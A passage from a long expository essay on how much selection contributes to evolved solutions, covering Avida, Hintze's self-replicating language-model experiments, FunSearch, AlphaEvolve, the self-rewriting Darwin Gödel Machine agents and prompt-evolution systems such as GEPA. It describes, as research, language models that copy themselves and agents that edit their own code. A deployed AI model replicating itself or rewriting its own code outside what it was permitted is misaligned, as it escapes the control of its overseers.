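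Leiby and colleagues found that three of the other populations had come to depend on citrate for a different purpose, as a carrier of iron that helps them grow on glucose. All twelve were still improving after 60,000 generations, although biologists might once have expected them to level off after a few thousand. Selection steadily improved existing abilities in every population, but the ability to feed on citrate evolved only once.

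### The computing cost of evolution

Before language models became capable, two estimates of the computation in natural evolution strongly influenced AI forecasts. Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) estimated the computing power needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems, assuming 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years. Finishing in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or roughly 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ operations in total, depending mostly on how much detail each neuron requires. Cotra's draft report on forecasting AI from biological quantities (2020) estimated 10⁴¹ operations by multiplying about 10²⁵ operations per second in all nervous systems by about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra used this figure as the most demanding of several possible requirements for training a transformative AI system.

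Trained models have become capable with far less computing than Cotra's figure. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) estimates that pretraining Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, took on the order of 10²³ operations, based on six operations per weight per token, 0.6 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens. That is about 10¹⁸ times less than Cotra's figure. In Hintze's tests, the model answered 79 of 100 factual questions and solved all 20 short programming tasks. The same formula with Ord's numbers for GPT-4 gives about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a training run a thousand times larger still would need less than a trillionth of Cotra's figure. Larger models also do much more than Qwen3-0.6B. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote nearly all the code for Hintze's study and ran every experiment in it, while Hintze prompted it and checked the results.

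This gap is an unfair comparison of gradient descent with selection. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they began with the products of both biological evolution and human culture. The evolutionary estimates also include everything that worms and insects computed over a billion years, most of which contributed nothing to human intelligence. The figure of 10⁴¹ operations is therefore a poor guide to what selection among AI outputs would need, since those outputs come from models that already have the capabilities gained in training.

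The figures could also be too low for a process that started from nothing. Shulman and Bostrom noted that observers can only exist on a planet where intelligence evolved, so one success on Earth is weak evidence of how many planets it would usually take for intelligence to evolve. Similarly, someone who had seen only the citrate-eating population would conclude that 31,000 generations are enough, but they weren't enough for the other eleven populations.

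### Why simpler functions have to pay

Most of the intermediate stages in the evolution of living organisms are gone, but researchers can save every ancestor of a digital organism, which is a computer program that copies itself with errors and competes for processing time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) traces how such programs evolve a complicated function on a platform called Avida.

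Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Copying replaced an instruction with a random one at a rate of 0.0025 per instruction, and sometimes inserted or deleted one, so a copy of the original program had 0.225 mutations on average. A program ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if it read in strings of ones and zeros and output the correct result of one of nine logical operations. The easiest operation doubled the program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two strings agree, multiplied it by 32. NAND was the only logical instruction available, and EQU takes at least five uses of it, plus instructions to move the intermediate results around. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

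After about 16,000 generations, 23 of the 50 populations could perform EQU. The researchers then changed what they rewarded:

| Rewarded operations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more variants, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. Some of the simpler operations had to be rewarded, but no particular one did, because EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two the researchers left unrewarded. The immediate parents of the first programs to perform EQU could already perform between four and eight of the other operations.

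The arithmetic from the first section fits this result. Specifying one of 26 possible instructions takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. Lenski and colleagues calculated that 16 mutations could in principle turn the ancestor into a program that performs EQU, so one particular route would need about 75 bits. The 50 unsuccessful populations tried about a billion variants between them. A billion random draws can be expected to find something with a one-in-a-billion chance, which is about 30 bits. Many different programs perform EQU, so the real requirement is below 75 bits, and the variants weren't independent draws, but the gap is wide enough to explain why none of these populations evolved EQU. When simpler operations are also rewarded, selection can accumulate the same bits a few at a time.

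Fitness rose and fell on the way to EQU. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th change along the winning lineage. Of those changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU stopped the program from performing NAND as a separate operation and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation after EQU had evolved, the program could no longer perform EQU. The program needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform EQU, and it also used 22 of these for simpler operations.

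In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) argued that such a detour is less surprising than it looks and results mostly from the settings. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s survives for about 1/s generations, and the second mutation has to occur in that time. If the two mutations occur at rates μ₁ and μ₂, the pair becomes established at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s, which is appreciable only when mutations are common. Most real organisms have much lower mutation rates at each site than the digital organisms did. Barton and Zuidema also stressed that EQU depends on a series of increasingly fit steps, which the reward table supplied. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the criticism that they had "stacked the deck" and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps.

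Avida is hard to classify as directed or undirected. Nobody picked the survivors, but the researchers wrote a table of rewards that rose with difficulty, which comes close to a stated objective. Selection produced a new ability from an ancestor that could perform none of the nine operations. It did not produce an optimizer, because a program that performs EQU follows a fixed sequence and cannot reach the result another way if something blocks it. Users who share prompts reward whatever is useful to them, and those rewards may not lead step by step to any particular ability.

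### Language models that copy themselves

Hintze's experiments apply the same approach to language models. In most of them, the organism's genome is a text of a few thousand characters. A program that Hintze calls the box runs this text as code, which trains a new, very small language model to reproduce the text. The box then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and the model's output becomes the genome of the next generation. The model picks each character at random according to its own probabilities, so a poorly trained model makes many errors, which are the mutations.

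The first working genome, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, copied itself exactly about 70 per cent of the time. All of the observed mutations were fatal, because the text was almost entirely code and nearly any error breaks code. To give selection something to act on, Hintze added 48 comment lines, where errors can't crash the program. A decoder in the code reads small sums from these lines to set the model's size, learning rate and training length. Hintze chose deliberately poor settings, under which only 5.5 per cent of the offspring were exact copies.

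A population of 100 such organisms then competed, each limited to 40 units of computing. The ancestor used 15.6 units to train itself and one more for each offspring, so it could produce 24. The box pooled all the offspring, including those that didn't work, and drew 100 at random for the next generation. This selection was undirected because nothing in the box measured copying fidelity or selected for it. Organisms that copied themselves well left more offspring that could reproduce.

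Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. The population started close to the error threshold, when each parent's 24 offspring included an average of 1.3 exact copies. For three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms worked. Two mutations then spread to every working organism. Each had deleted a line break, which joined two of the comment lines and made both unreadable to the decoder. The first mutation made the model slightly wider and its training slightly longer, and 12 of its carrier's 21 copies were exact. The second multiplied the learning rate by two and a half, and 21 of its carrier's 25 copies were exact.

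By Kimura's measure, taking a variant from one organism in 100 to all of them adds log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits, so the two variants together account for about 13 bits. So few bits could produce such a large improvement mostly because of the design. The decoder had settings that could evolve, the ancestor's were wrong, and selection changed two of them. Even the ancestor sometimes copied itself perfectly, and selection made that ability reliable.

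Small changes in the rules had drastic effects. In an earlier version, the box chose parents in proportion to how few resources they used in training, regardless of whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out one generation later.

Material that was not under selection decayed. Hintze gave one lineage a short story to carry, and after 300 steps the story had lost its title and about 40 per cent of its length. Another lineage carried 100 facts, and 26 of the lines had changed after the same number of steps. One had become the garbled question "Sporo played at Wimbledon?", which still had the answer "tennis". The lineage with the story also reduced the resources needed to make a copy more than 20,000-fold by discarding the part of the network that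 relates characters to each other, which wasn't needed to recite a fixed text.

### A controller for a memory task

Another lineage had a task, which was to catch falling blocks two cells wide and avoid those four cells wide. The agent is six cells wide and sits at the bottom of a small grid while a block falls diagonally towards it. Its four sensors have a gap in the middle, so one reading isn't enough to tell the sizes apart, and the agent has to remember earlier ones. The controller is a line of 64 letters, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory. Each letter specifies one of twelve possible pairs of a movement and a new memory state. A random controller handles about 47 per cent of the 80 test cases correctly, and the best one without memory handles 77.5 per cent.

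At every step, the current organism produced 20 offspring. The box scored their controllers on the 80 cases and continued with the best one that could still reproduce, so this was directed selection. The lineage passed the best memoryless score within 8 steps, reached 90 per cent at step 41 and was perfect at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. When Hintze held the final controller's memory at zero, its score fell to 50 per cent, so it relied on its memory. It counts as an optimizer in the sense used here, though a very narrow one, because all it can do is catch a small block from every starting column by moving left or right as needed.

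Specifying 64 letters from an alphabet of twelve takes at most 229 bits (64 × log₂ 12). Choosing the best of twenty supplies up to 4.3 bits by the simple ceiling and about 2.95 by the more exact formula, so 107 choices supply roughly 316 to 462 bits, enough to specify every letter. Those choices required scoring only about 2,100 controllers, whereas random guessing would need around 10⁶⁹ attempts to hit one particular controller.

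At least a quarter of the available bits went unused. Copying errors account for some of this. The organism trained its model to vary the controller, so each offspring differed from its parent in about 4 of the 64 letters, and since the parent always died, good letters were often lost. At that error rate, only about 2 per cent of the offspring had an unchanged controller. Eigen's formula with σ = 20 then gives a limit of about 50 letters, fewer than the controller's 64. The lineage probably exceeded this limit because some letters matter little or not at all, which also means that it needed fewer than 229 bits. Hintze stopped reporting at the first perfect score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lineage could have kept that score.

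The language model contributed only random changes to the search. Hintze ran the same procedure 30 times with an ordinary program mutating the letters, and the controller improved about as fast. In program search by language models, by contrast, the model proposes changes that are likely to work. The controller could evolve because its score rose in small steps and errors in its letters couldn't damage the copying code.

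### When the weights are the genome

The last set of evolution experiments removed that protection. The organism passed on its weights directly, without retraining. The weights produced a program that copied them, added random changes and saved the result as the child. The program also contained a controller for the same block-catching task. The box scored each controller and chose high scorers as parents more often, so selection was again directed. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled half of the cases correctly, and surviving organisms reached only 57 to 60 per cent on average. No population came close to a perfect controller.

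At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. An organism had 10,761 weights, each with a one in 10,000 chance of changing, so an average copy contained about one mutation. Code made up 1,430 of the 2,030 characters that the weights had to produce. Most mutations with a visible effect therefore damaged the code, and they built up faster than selection removed them. At the lowest rate, only about one copy in thirty had a mutation, which was safer but left little variation for improving the controller.

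Twelve populations at the highest rate survived in another way. In each of them, a mutation inserted "#0" into the line of code that changes the weights. In Python, everything after a "#" is a comment, so the line no longer did anything and every copy became exact. These organisms took over because their children no longer had fatal mutations, which was a large advantage. Evolution in those populations then stopped. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero, and all 80 populations under that rule died out.

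The failure occurs because the same random changes affect both the controller and the machinery that copies it. The controller needs variation to improve at the task, but the copying machinery works best without any. Evolution strategies also add random noise to weights, and they improve much larger models, but an outside program makes the copies, so the noise can't break the copying process. Shared prompts are also copied from outside, by people and software, so a bad rewrite may produce a useless prompt but can't damage the means of copying the next one.

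To evolve by rebuilding itself, a capable model would also have to pass on what it has learned. Hintze tested one generation of this with Qwen3-0.6B, which generated text and trained a fresh network on it. After 2 billion tokens and about two days on a data-centre processor, the child reproduced the genome almost perfectly but had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Training 100 children more thoroughly, on 10 billion tokens each, would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. Qwen3-0.6B also couldn't have written its own genome. Five leading commercial models and two open ones wrote a working replicator when Hintze asked, but the smallest of them has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, which was small enough to copy.

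## Genetic programming before and after language models

Researchers evolved programs in Avida to study evolution. Genetic programming uses much the same process to breed programs that someone needs, such as a circuit design or a formula that fits some data. The changes to the programs were random for the first few decades, but in several recent systems a language model writes them. The rest of the process has changed less, so comparing the old and new methods shows how much depends on the mutation operator. Selection is directed in both, because a person decides what the score measures.

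### Breeding programs with random edits

Genetic programming usually treats a program as a tree. For example, max(x + x, x + 3y) has "max" at the root, the two sums on the branches below it, and x, y and 3 at the tips. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, give the standard procedure:

1. The computer builds a population of random trees from operations, variables and constants that the user has listed.
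2. It runs every program and scores how close its behaviour comes to what the user wants.
3. To choose a parent, it typically draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them. With four programs in the draw, this supplies at most two bits.
4. It makes a child by crossover or mutation. Crossover copies one parent and replaces a random branch with a random branch from another parent. Mutation randomly alters part of a single parent.
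5. The children form the next generation, and the computer repeats the process from step 2 until a program is good enough or the run reaches its limit.

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, lists 76 results that met standards such as matching a patented invention. One of them, from 1996, is a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The evolving programs were instructions for growing a circuit from a very simple one. The best circuit in the first generation, which was random, had a single capacitor and filtered the signal only slightly. The best circuit of the run was a ladder with seven rungs, each made of a capacitor and an inductor, and it matched a design George Campbell patented in 1917.

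Such results took a lot of computing. Koza's group produced 28 of them between 1987 and 2002 on five successive computer systems. The first system produced none, and the last was 13,900 times as fast as the first.

### Why the method stalled on larger programs

Koza observes that the best program in a first generation tends to have only one or a few working parts, because several parts have to be connected correctly and have matching values. If a random part had one chance in ten of having a useful place and a suitable value, one in ten single-part circuits would work, but only one in 10¹⁴ circuits with fourteen parts, the number in the finished filter. Selection could still produce that filter, probably because most added parts made it a little better. In many other tasks, an unfinished program earns no reward. Three quarters of a sorting routine may sort no better than an empty program,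 and the Avida populations had the same problem when only EQU earned a reward.

Random edits also become more harmful as programs grow. The more the parts depend on each other, the more likely an edit is to damage something that worked. Crossover swaps complete branches, so the child is still a valid program, but a branch that was useful in one program is rarely useful in another. Programs also tend to bloat, accumulating code that adds little or nothing to their score. Bloated programs take longer to run, and many edits fall in code that has no effect.

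### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaced random edits with a language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values. The researchers wrote the evaluator, which scored each program by the set it produced, and a skeleton program that added points in order of priority. Only the function that assigned the priorities evolved. At each step the model received two earlier versions of this function, sorted by score, and wrote the next version. The model, Codey, had been trained on a large amount of code, and its weights stayed fixed.

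With around a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. It was far from reliable, since only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* also describes what happened when the researchers removed parts of the system. They used a related problem in which a perfect answer has 3,003 vectors:

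| Version | Runs that found the perfect answer |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single population instead of several separate ones | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the initial prompt repeated | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

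The difference between two successes in five runs and none in five is weak evidence, but the average scores show the same pattern, and they fell most when evolution or the skeleton was removed. The result for random edits is clearer. Those runs continued for more than 50 million programs, about 25 times as many as FunSearch needed, and levelled off at least 240 vectors short, even though the researchers had tuned the random edits so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. The random edits still did better than the researchers had expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary process. On this problem, neither the model nor selection was enough alone.

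### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch, edits entire files, up to hundreds of lines long. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The prompts to the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, contain earlier programs with their scores and any background that the user adds. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of candidates, whereas FunSearch needed millions. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also evolved a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

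The improved program for finding such matrix methods took 15 successive changes. If AlphaEvolve had picked each change from as many as 10,000 candidates, selection would have supplied at most 13.3 bits each time, or about 200 bits in all. At the first section's rate for random typing, 200 bits can specify 42 characters, but the changes added well over a hundred lines of code. Almost everything in those lines came from the model's training, and selection determined which of its proposals survived.

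Selection still mattered. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its own earlier successes, results were clearly worse on both problems they tested. Results were also worse when they used only a small model, though more search can partly make up for a weaker model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind. On a circle-packing problem, three commercial models in that system beat AlphaEvolve's result within the normal budget, while the smaller gpt-oss-20B needed 50 extra rounds.

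Knowledge from outside the model can also help. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), evolution that relied on the model's own knowledge raised the score on a molecular prediction task from 0.791 to 0.797, all in the first generation. When the system could also look up research, the score reached 0.815.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

If the model supplies most of the knowledge, sampling many independent programs from it and keeping the best might work as well as evolution. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared this plain sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine.

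A slightly more elaborate method did so on six. It requested a batch of programs, dropped those that failed to run, and showed the model a random selection of the rest before requesting the next batch. The researchers used the score only at the end, to pick the best program. On ten further tasks, with 50 programs per method, plain sampling and the batch method each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Evolution compared better in machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, where the batch method beat AIDE, a specialized evolutionary system, on six of ten, but plain sampling did so on only two.

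The researchers had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run on each mathematical problem, so some of those wins may be luck. Neither simple method came close to one of AlphaEvolve's published results, an arrangement in 11 dimensions of 593 spheres that all touch a central one. Both simple methods reached 438 spheres, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help.

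These results are easier to reconcile with the FunSearch experiments if the value of selection depends on the model. Codey needed a long series of small improvements, but a stronger model can often write a comparable program in one attempt, so selection has fewer improvements to accumulate. The budgets also differed greatly, although Gideoni and colleagues cite later work in which a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, with experiments costing hundreds of dollars each.

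Reformulating the problem made more difference than changing the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all of them reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known circle packing in all three runs with hints but only one of three without them.

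Relying on a model for changes can also reduce the variation that selection needs. *TurboEvolve* (2026) reports that separate requests with similar context can return near-duplicates, so its system asks for several distinct programs in one response. *CVEvolve* (2026) lets the model inspect the data, write its own tests and revise its design within each round before submitting anything. On a scientific data-processing task, its best program had an error of 0.12 on unseen data, compared with 0.23 for an open-source version of AlphaEvolve after 500 rounds.

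### What happens without a reliable score

All these systems depend on an automatic score, and a good one is hard to design. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

When scores are noisy, selection favors lucky variants. Gideoni and colleagues examined systems that evolve scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a model to answer a question. These systems typically test each scaffold on only about 100 questions. The winners' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. This majority vote lost only about five points on the new questions, which were probably somewhat harder. When the researchers retested the most promising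 scaffolds on more questions before choosing, plain sampling found one about as good as the majority vote. Most people who recommend a prompt have tried it far fewer than 100 times.

A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which agents generate variants of themselves and keep the one an evaluator rates best. Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation when the evaluator is correct, although the benefit approaches a ceiling on hard problems. When the evaluator is mistaken, extra variants only bring the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but this may take a long time. The model is very simple, with only two possible actions, but the same reasoning could apply to users who reward answers for being agreeable.

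The largest search of 2026 may have needed a score only at the end. Lo and Zhao recount how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on promising results. After 88 hours they had a proof that a singularity can form in finite time under smooth external forcing, and they spent another 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean could confirm the finished proof, but the agents probably judged which partial results to pursue. Capable models may therefore be able to replace some automatic scoring during a search.

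People who share prompts and agents have no evaluator like AlphaEvolve's. They can still drop whatever fails and ask a model to improve the rest, much like Gideoni and colleagues' batch method. That method did surprisingly well, so undirected selection might improve AI outputs without accurate scores along the way. However, the method used a score to identify its best program, and people sharing prompts and agents may have no dependable way to identify theirs.

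### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies code evolution to coding agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it replaces the proof with a test. The system started with one agent, consisting of a language model with fixed weights and a small program that let it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analysed logs of its own performance, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new agent entered the archive if it could still edit code.

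The evaluator was SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks with automatic tests. The success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent over a run of about two weeks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Agents first attempted 10 tasks, then the better ones continued to 60 and the strongest to 200. At a success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points with 60 tasks and 3.5 with 200. The overall gain is much too large to be noise, but choices between similar agents could easily have been wrong.

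Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. This suggests that the improved agents were better at improving themselves as well as at the benchmark. In the other, each change had to build on the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system could return to older agents or continue from ones that had temporarily become worse. Two ancestors of its best agent had scored lower than their parents.

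The improvements were mostly better ways of using the model. The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file, replace specific text, and make several attempts at a task, from which a model picked the best. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model not used during selection, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. Selection therefore seems to have exposed abilities that the models already had. Researchers could check this by giving the original agent many attempts and plain instructions to work as the evolved agents do.

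Later systems changed how selection and modification work. The Huxley–Gödel Machine scores an agent partly on its descendants' performance, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Selecting agents only by their own scores can discard one whose descendants would have performed better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could rewrite its own code but not the program that chose parents and maintained the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which the procedure for making modifications can itself change.

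### Optimizers or good solutions

FunSearch's priority function is a good solution but not an optimizer, because it is a fixed formula that could not compensate if part of the procedure failed. Many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical programs are search methods, each given a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. Such a program is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It can also improve many different starting constructions, so it resembles Flint's square-root program. However, the user supplied the objective, and for matrix multiplication the starting program already used gradient descent, so evolution improved an existing optimizer.

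Evolved controllers are another narrow case. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), raising the number of model calls from 45 to 200 increased a control program's success rate from 40 to 70 per cent and shortened its code from 80 to 59 lines. A controller that responds to the current state can reach its target from different starting positions, and it passes the behavioural test if it also recovers from disturbances.

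The coding agents are much more flexible. If one edit fails, an agent can read the error and try a different edit, so it passes the behavioural test. But the first agent in the archive could already do this, because the language model inside it chose each action. Evolution made the agent succeed more often, but the goal of passing the tests came from the task description.

It is harder to say whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had a goal of improving themselves. They repeatedly rewrote their own code, and later agents were better at it, but the outer program selected each parent and gave it the proposed feature as an ordinary coding task. The same agent would presumably have worked just as readily on someone else's code. Self-improvement was therefore a goal of the system as a whole, and the researchers had built it into the outer program, which could not evolve.

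## Evolved prompts with and without a stated objective

An evolved program is useful mainly to people who can run it, but anyone can paste a prompt into a chat window, so prompts are closer to the AI outputs that people pass around. Most researchers who evolve prompts select them by a score. Pilgrim and colleagues instead put prompts in a simulated market and told neither the agents nor the rewriting model what the market paid for. In nearly all of this work, the model's weights stay fixed and only the text changes.

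### Prompts bred by score

The early systems kept the standard evolutionary procedure and had a language model change the prompts. *EvoPrompt* (2023) did this with a genetic algorithm and with differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Across 31 datasets, the evolved prompts consistently did better than instructions written by people.

*Promptbreeder* (2023) also evolved the instructions for changing prompts. Each member of its population typically had two task prompts and a mutation prompt, which told the model how to rewrite them. A mutation prompt that produced good task prompts survived along with them. One prompt that evolved for mathematics contained the familiar school instruction "Show all your working". Selection showed that the instruction helped, but it had surely appeared many times in the model's training data.

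### Learning from failures

A later system, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe, gives the model much more to work with than a score. It improves systems that call a language model several times with a different prompt for each step, such as one that searches for documents, summarizes them and then searches again. GEPA works as follows:

1. It starts from very simple prompts and sets aside some of the training problems for comparing candidates.
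2. It picks a candidate and runs it on a small batch of the other problems. It records everything the model wrote, the results from any tools, and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A model reads this record and the score, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and drops it if the score has not improved.
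5. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the new version on all the comparison problems and adds it to the pool.
6. To choose the next parent, it lists the candidates with the top score on each comparison problem. It removes any that another candidate outclasses overall and draws one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more problems.

The last step preserves variety. A prompt with a mediocre average stays in the pool if it solves a problem that the others fail to solve. Agrawal and colleagues tested how much this mattered by changing only the selection rule. With GEPA's rule, the average score on four tasks rose by 12.4 percentage points. It rose by 6.1 points when they always continued from the candidate with the best average, and by 5.1 when they kept the top four. In the run they illustrate, continuing from the best candidate produced one improvement and then got stuck.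 People who all copy the same popular prompt may get stuck in the same way.

The evolved prompts contain a lot of specific advice. One starting prompt was only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA turned it into about a page of instructions with worked examples. For instance, if the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the population of the whole region, the model should search for the region.

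### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trained the weights of the same model, Qwen3 8B, on 24,000 attempts per task. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
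| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average, although it did clearly worse on AIME. On IFBench, it found its best prompt after 678 attempts, about 35 times fewer than GRPO used. Most of GEPA's attempts served only to compare candidate prompts, and it needed to learn from just 79 to 737 attempts per task to find its best prompts.

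Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA raised the AIME score of another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, from 49.3 to 59.3 per cent. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) retested the published GEPA prompts for that model in *Simplicity is Enough*, and the evolved prompt averaged below 50.7 per cent over five runs. AIME has only 30 problems, so a few lucky answers change the score noticeably. The 19-point lead over GRPO on HotpotQA is much harder to explain by luck.

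Prompts and weights also seem to improve in different ways. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, combined prompt evolution with reinforcement learning. Their model attempted each problem under several system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They used every attempt both to adjust the weights through reinforcement learning and to rank the prompts, and the ranking determined which prompt would reproduce. An unchanged copy of the model read the attempts made under the winning prompt, wrote down lessons and edited the prompt accordingly.

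On BeyondAIME, a set of problems at least as hard as AIME's, reinforcement learning alone scored 38.8 per cent, and combining it with prompt evolution raised the score to 45.1. On AIME 2025 the figures were 56.3 and 60.6. Evolution alone did better than reinforcement learning alone on both tests, but it improved quickly and then levelled off. On a task that required repeated web searches, it reached only 34.0 per cent, against 44.2 for reinforcement learning and 48.6 for both together. The researchers suggest that prompts are better suited to knowledge that can be put into words, and weights to skills that take practice. Some of the evolved rules were mathematically wrong but still helped the model solve problems, and selection by score cannot detect that kind of error.

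### Why a written trace is worth more than a score

A pass/fail score provides at most one bit per attempt. Suppose a model writes a 500-line program that doesn't compile. A score of zero shows only that something is wrong. An error message that identifies the faulty line provides about nine bits, because it picks out one line in 500, and it usually gives the kind of error as well. A model that has read thousands of such messages can often infer the correction.

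Standard reinforcement learning reduces all this to one number. GEPA uses the text, so most of its improvement in each round happens in step 3, before selection. Step 4, which keeps or drops the new version, adds at most one bit of information.

Several experiments measured the effect of detailed feedback by withholding some of it. *optimize_anything* (2026) compared a single overall score with separate scores for each aspect of an answer. With separate scores, the system reached the same level after about 100 attempts instead of about 600, and its final test score was 86.3 instead of 82.5. *MoMHa* (2026) evolved the software around a model, and its best accuracy on a text-classification task was 41 per cent with scores alone and 57 per cent with full traces. Adding a written summary to the scores gave only 35 per cent, perhaps because the summary hid which call to the model had failed. Written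 feedback therefore does not always improve on scores alone.

Dumitrescu and colleagues found that a strong model can sometimes improve prompts without full traces. In their system, ReAPO, one agent runs the current prompts, studies the worst failures, revises the prompts, and keeps or undoes the revision, without maintaining a population. With GPT-4.1 Mini revising the prompts, ReAPO reached 68.5 per cent on HotpotQA when given full traces. When given only an overall score, it couldn't improve on the starting prompt, which scored 39.3 per cent. With GPT-5, it reached 68.2 per cent with traces and 66.8 per cent without them.

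GPT-5 probably knew from its training what a good prompt for such a well-known task looks like. To check this, the researchers used tasks from business software. Withholding the traces lowered the score by less than one point on database queries, a very common task. On scheduling meetings, a more specialized task, the score was 71.1 per cent with traces and 36.1 per cent without them. The starting prompt had scored 51.4 per cent, so without traces the model had made the prompts worse by guessing.

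Ordinary users can supply traces too. Someone who pastes a bad answer into a chat and asks for a better prompt is doing roughly what GEPA does in step 3. Each such improvement has a local objective, even if nobody directs how the prompts spread afterwards.

### How much selection contributed

ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on most of the six public tasks, using 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer attempts. It usually made five revisions and returned the best of the six versions. That choice supplies at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information, and the five decisions to keep or undo a revision supply at most five more. These bits can't account for an improvement from 39 to 68 per cent on HotpotQA, so most of it must have come from the model's reading of its failures.

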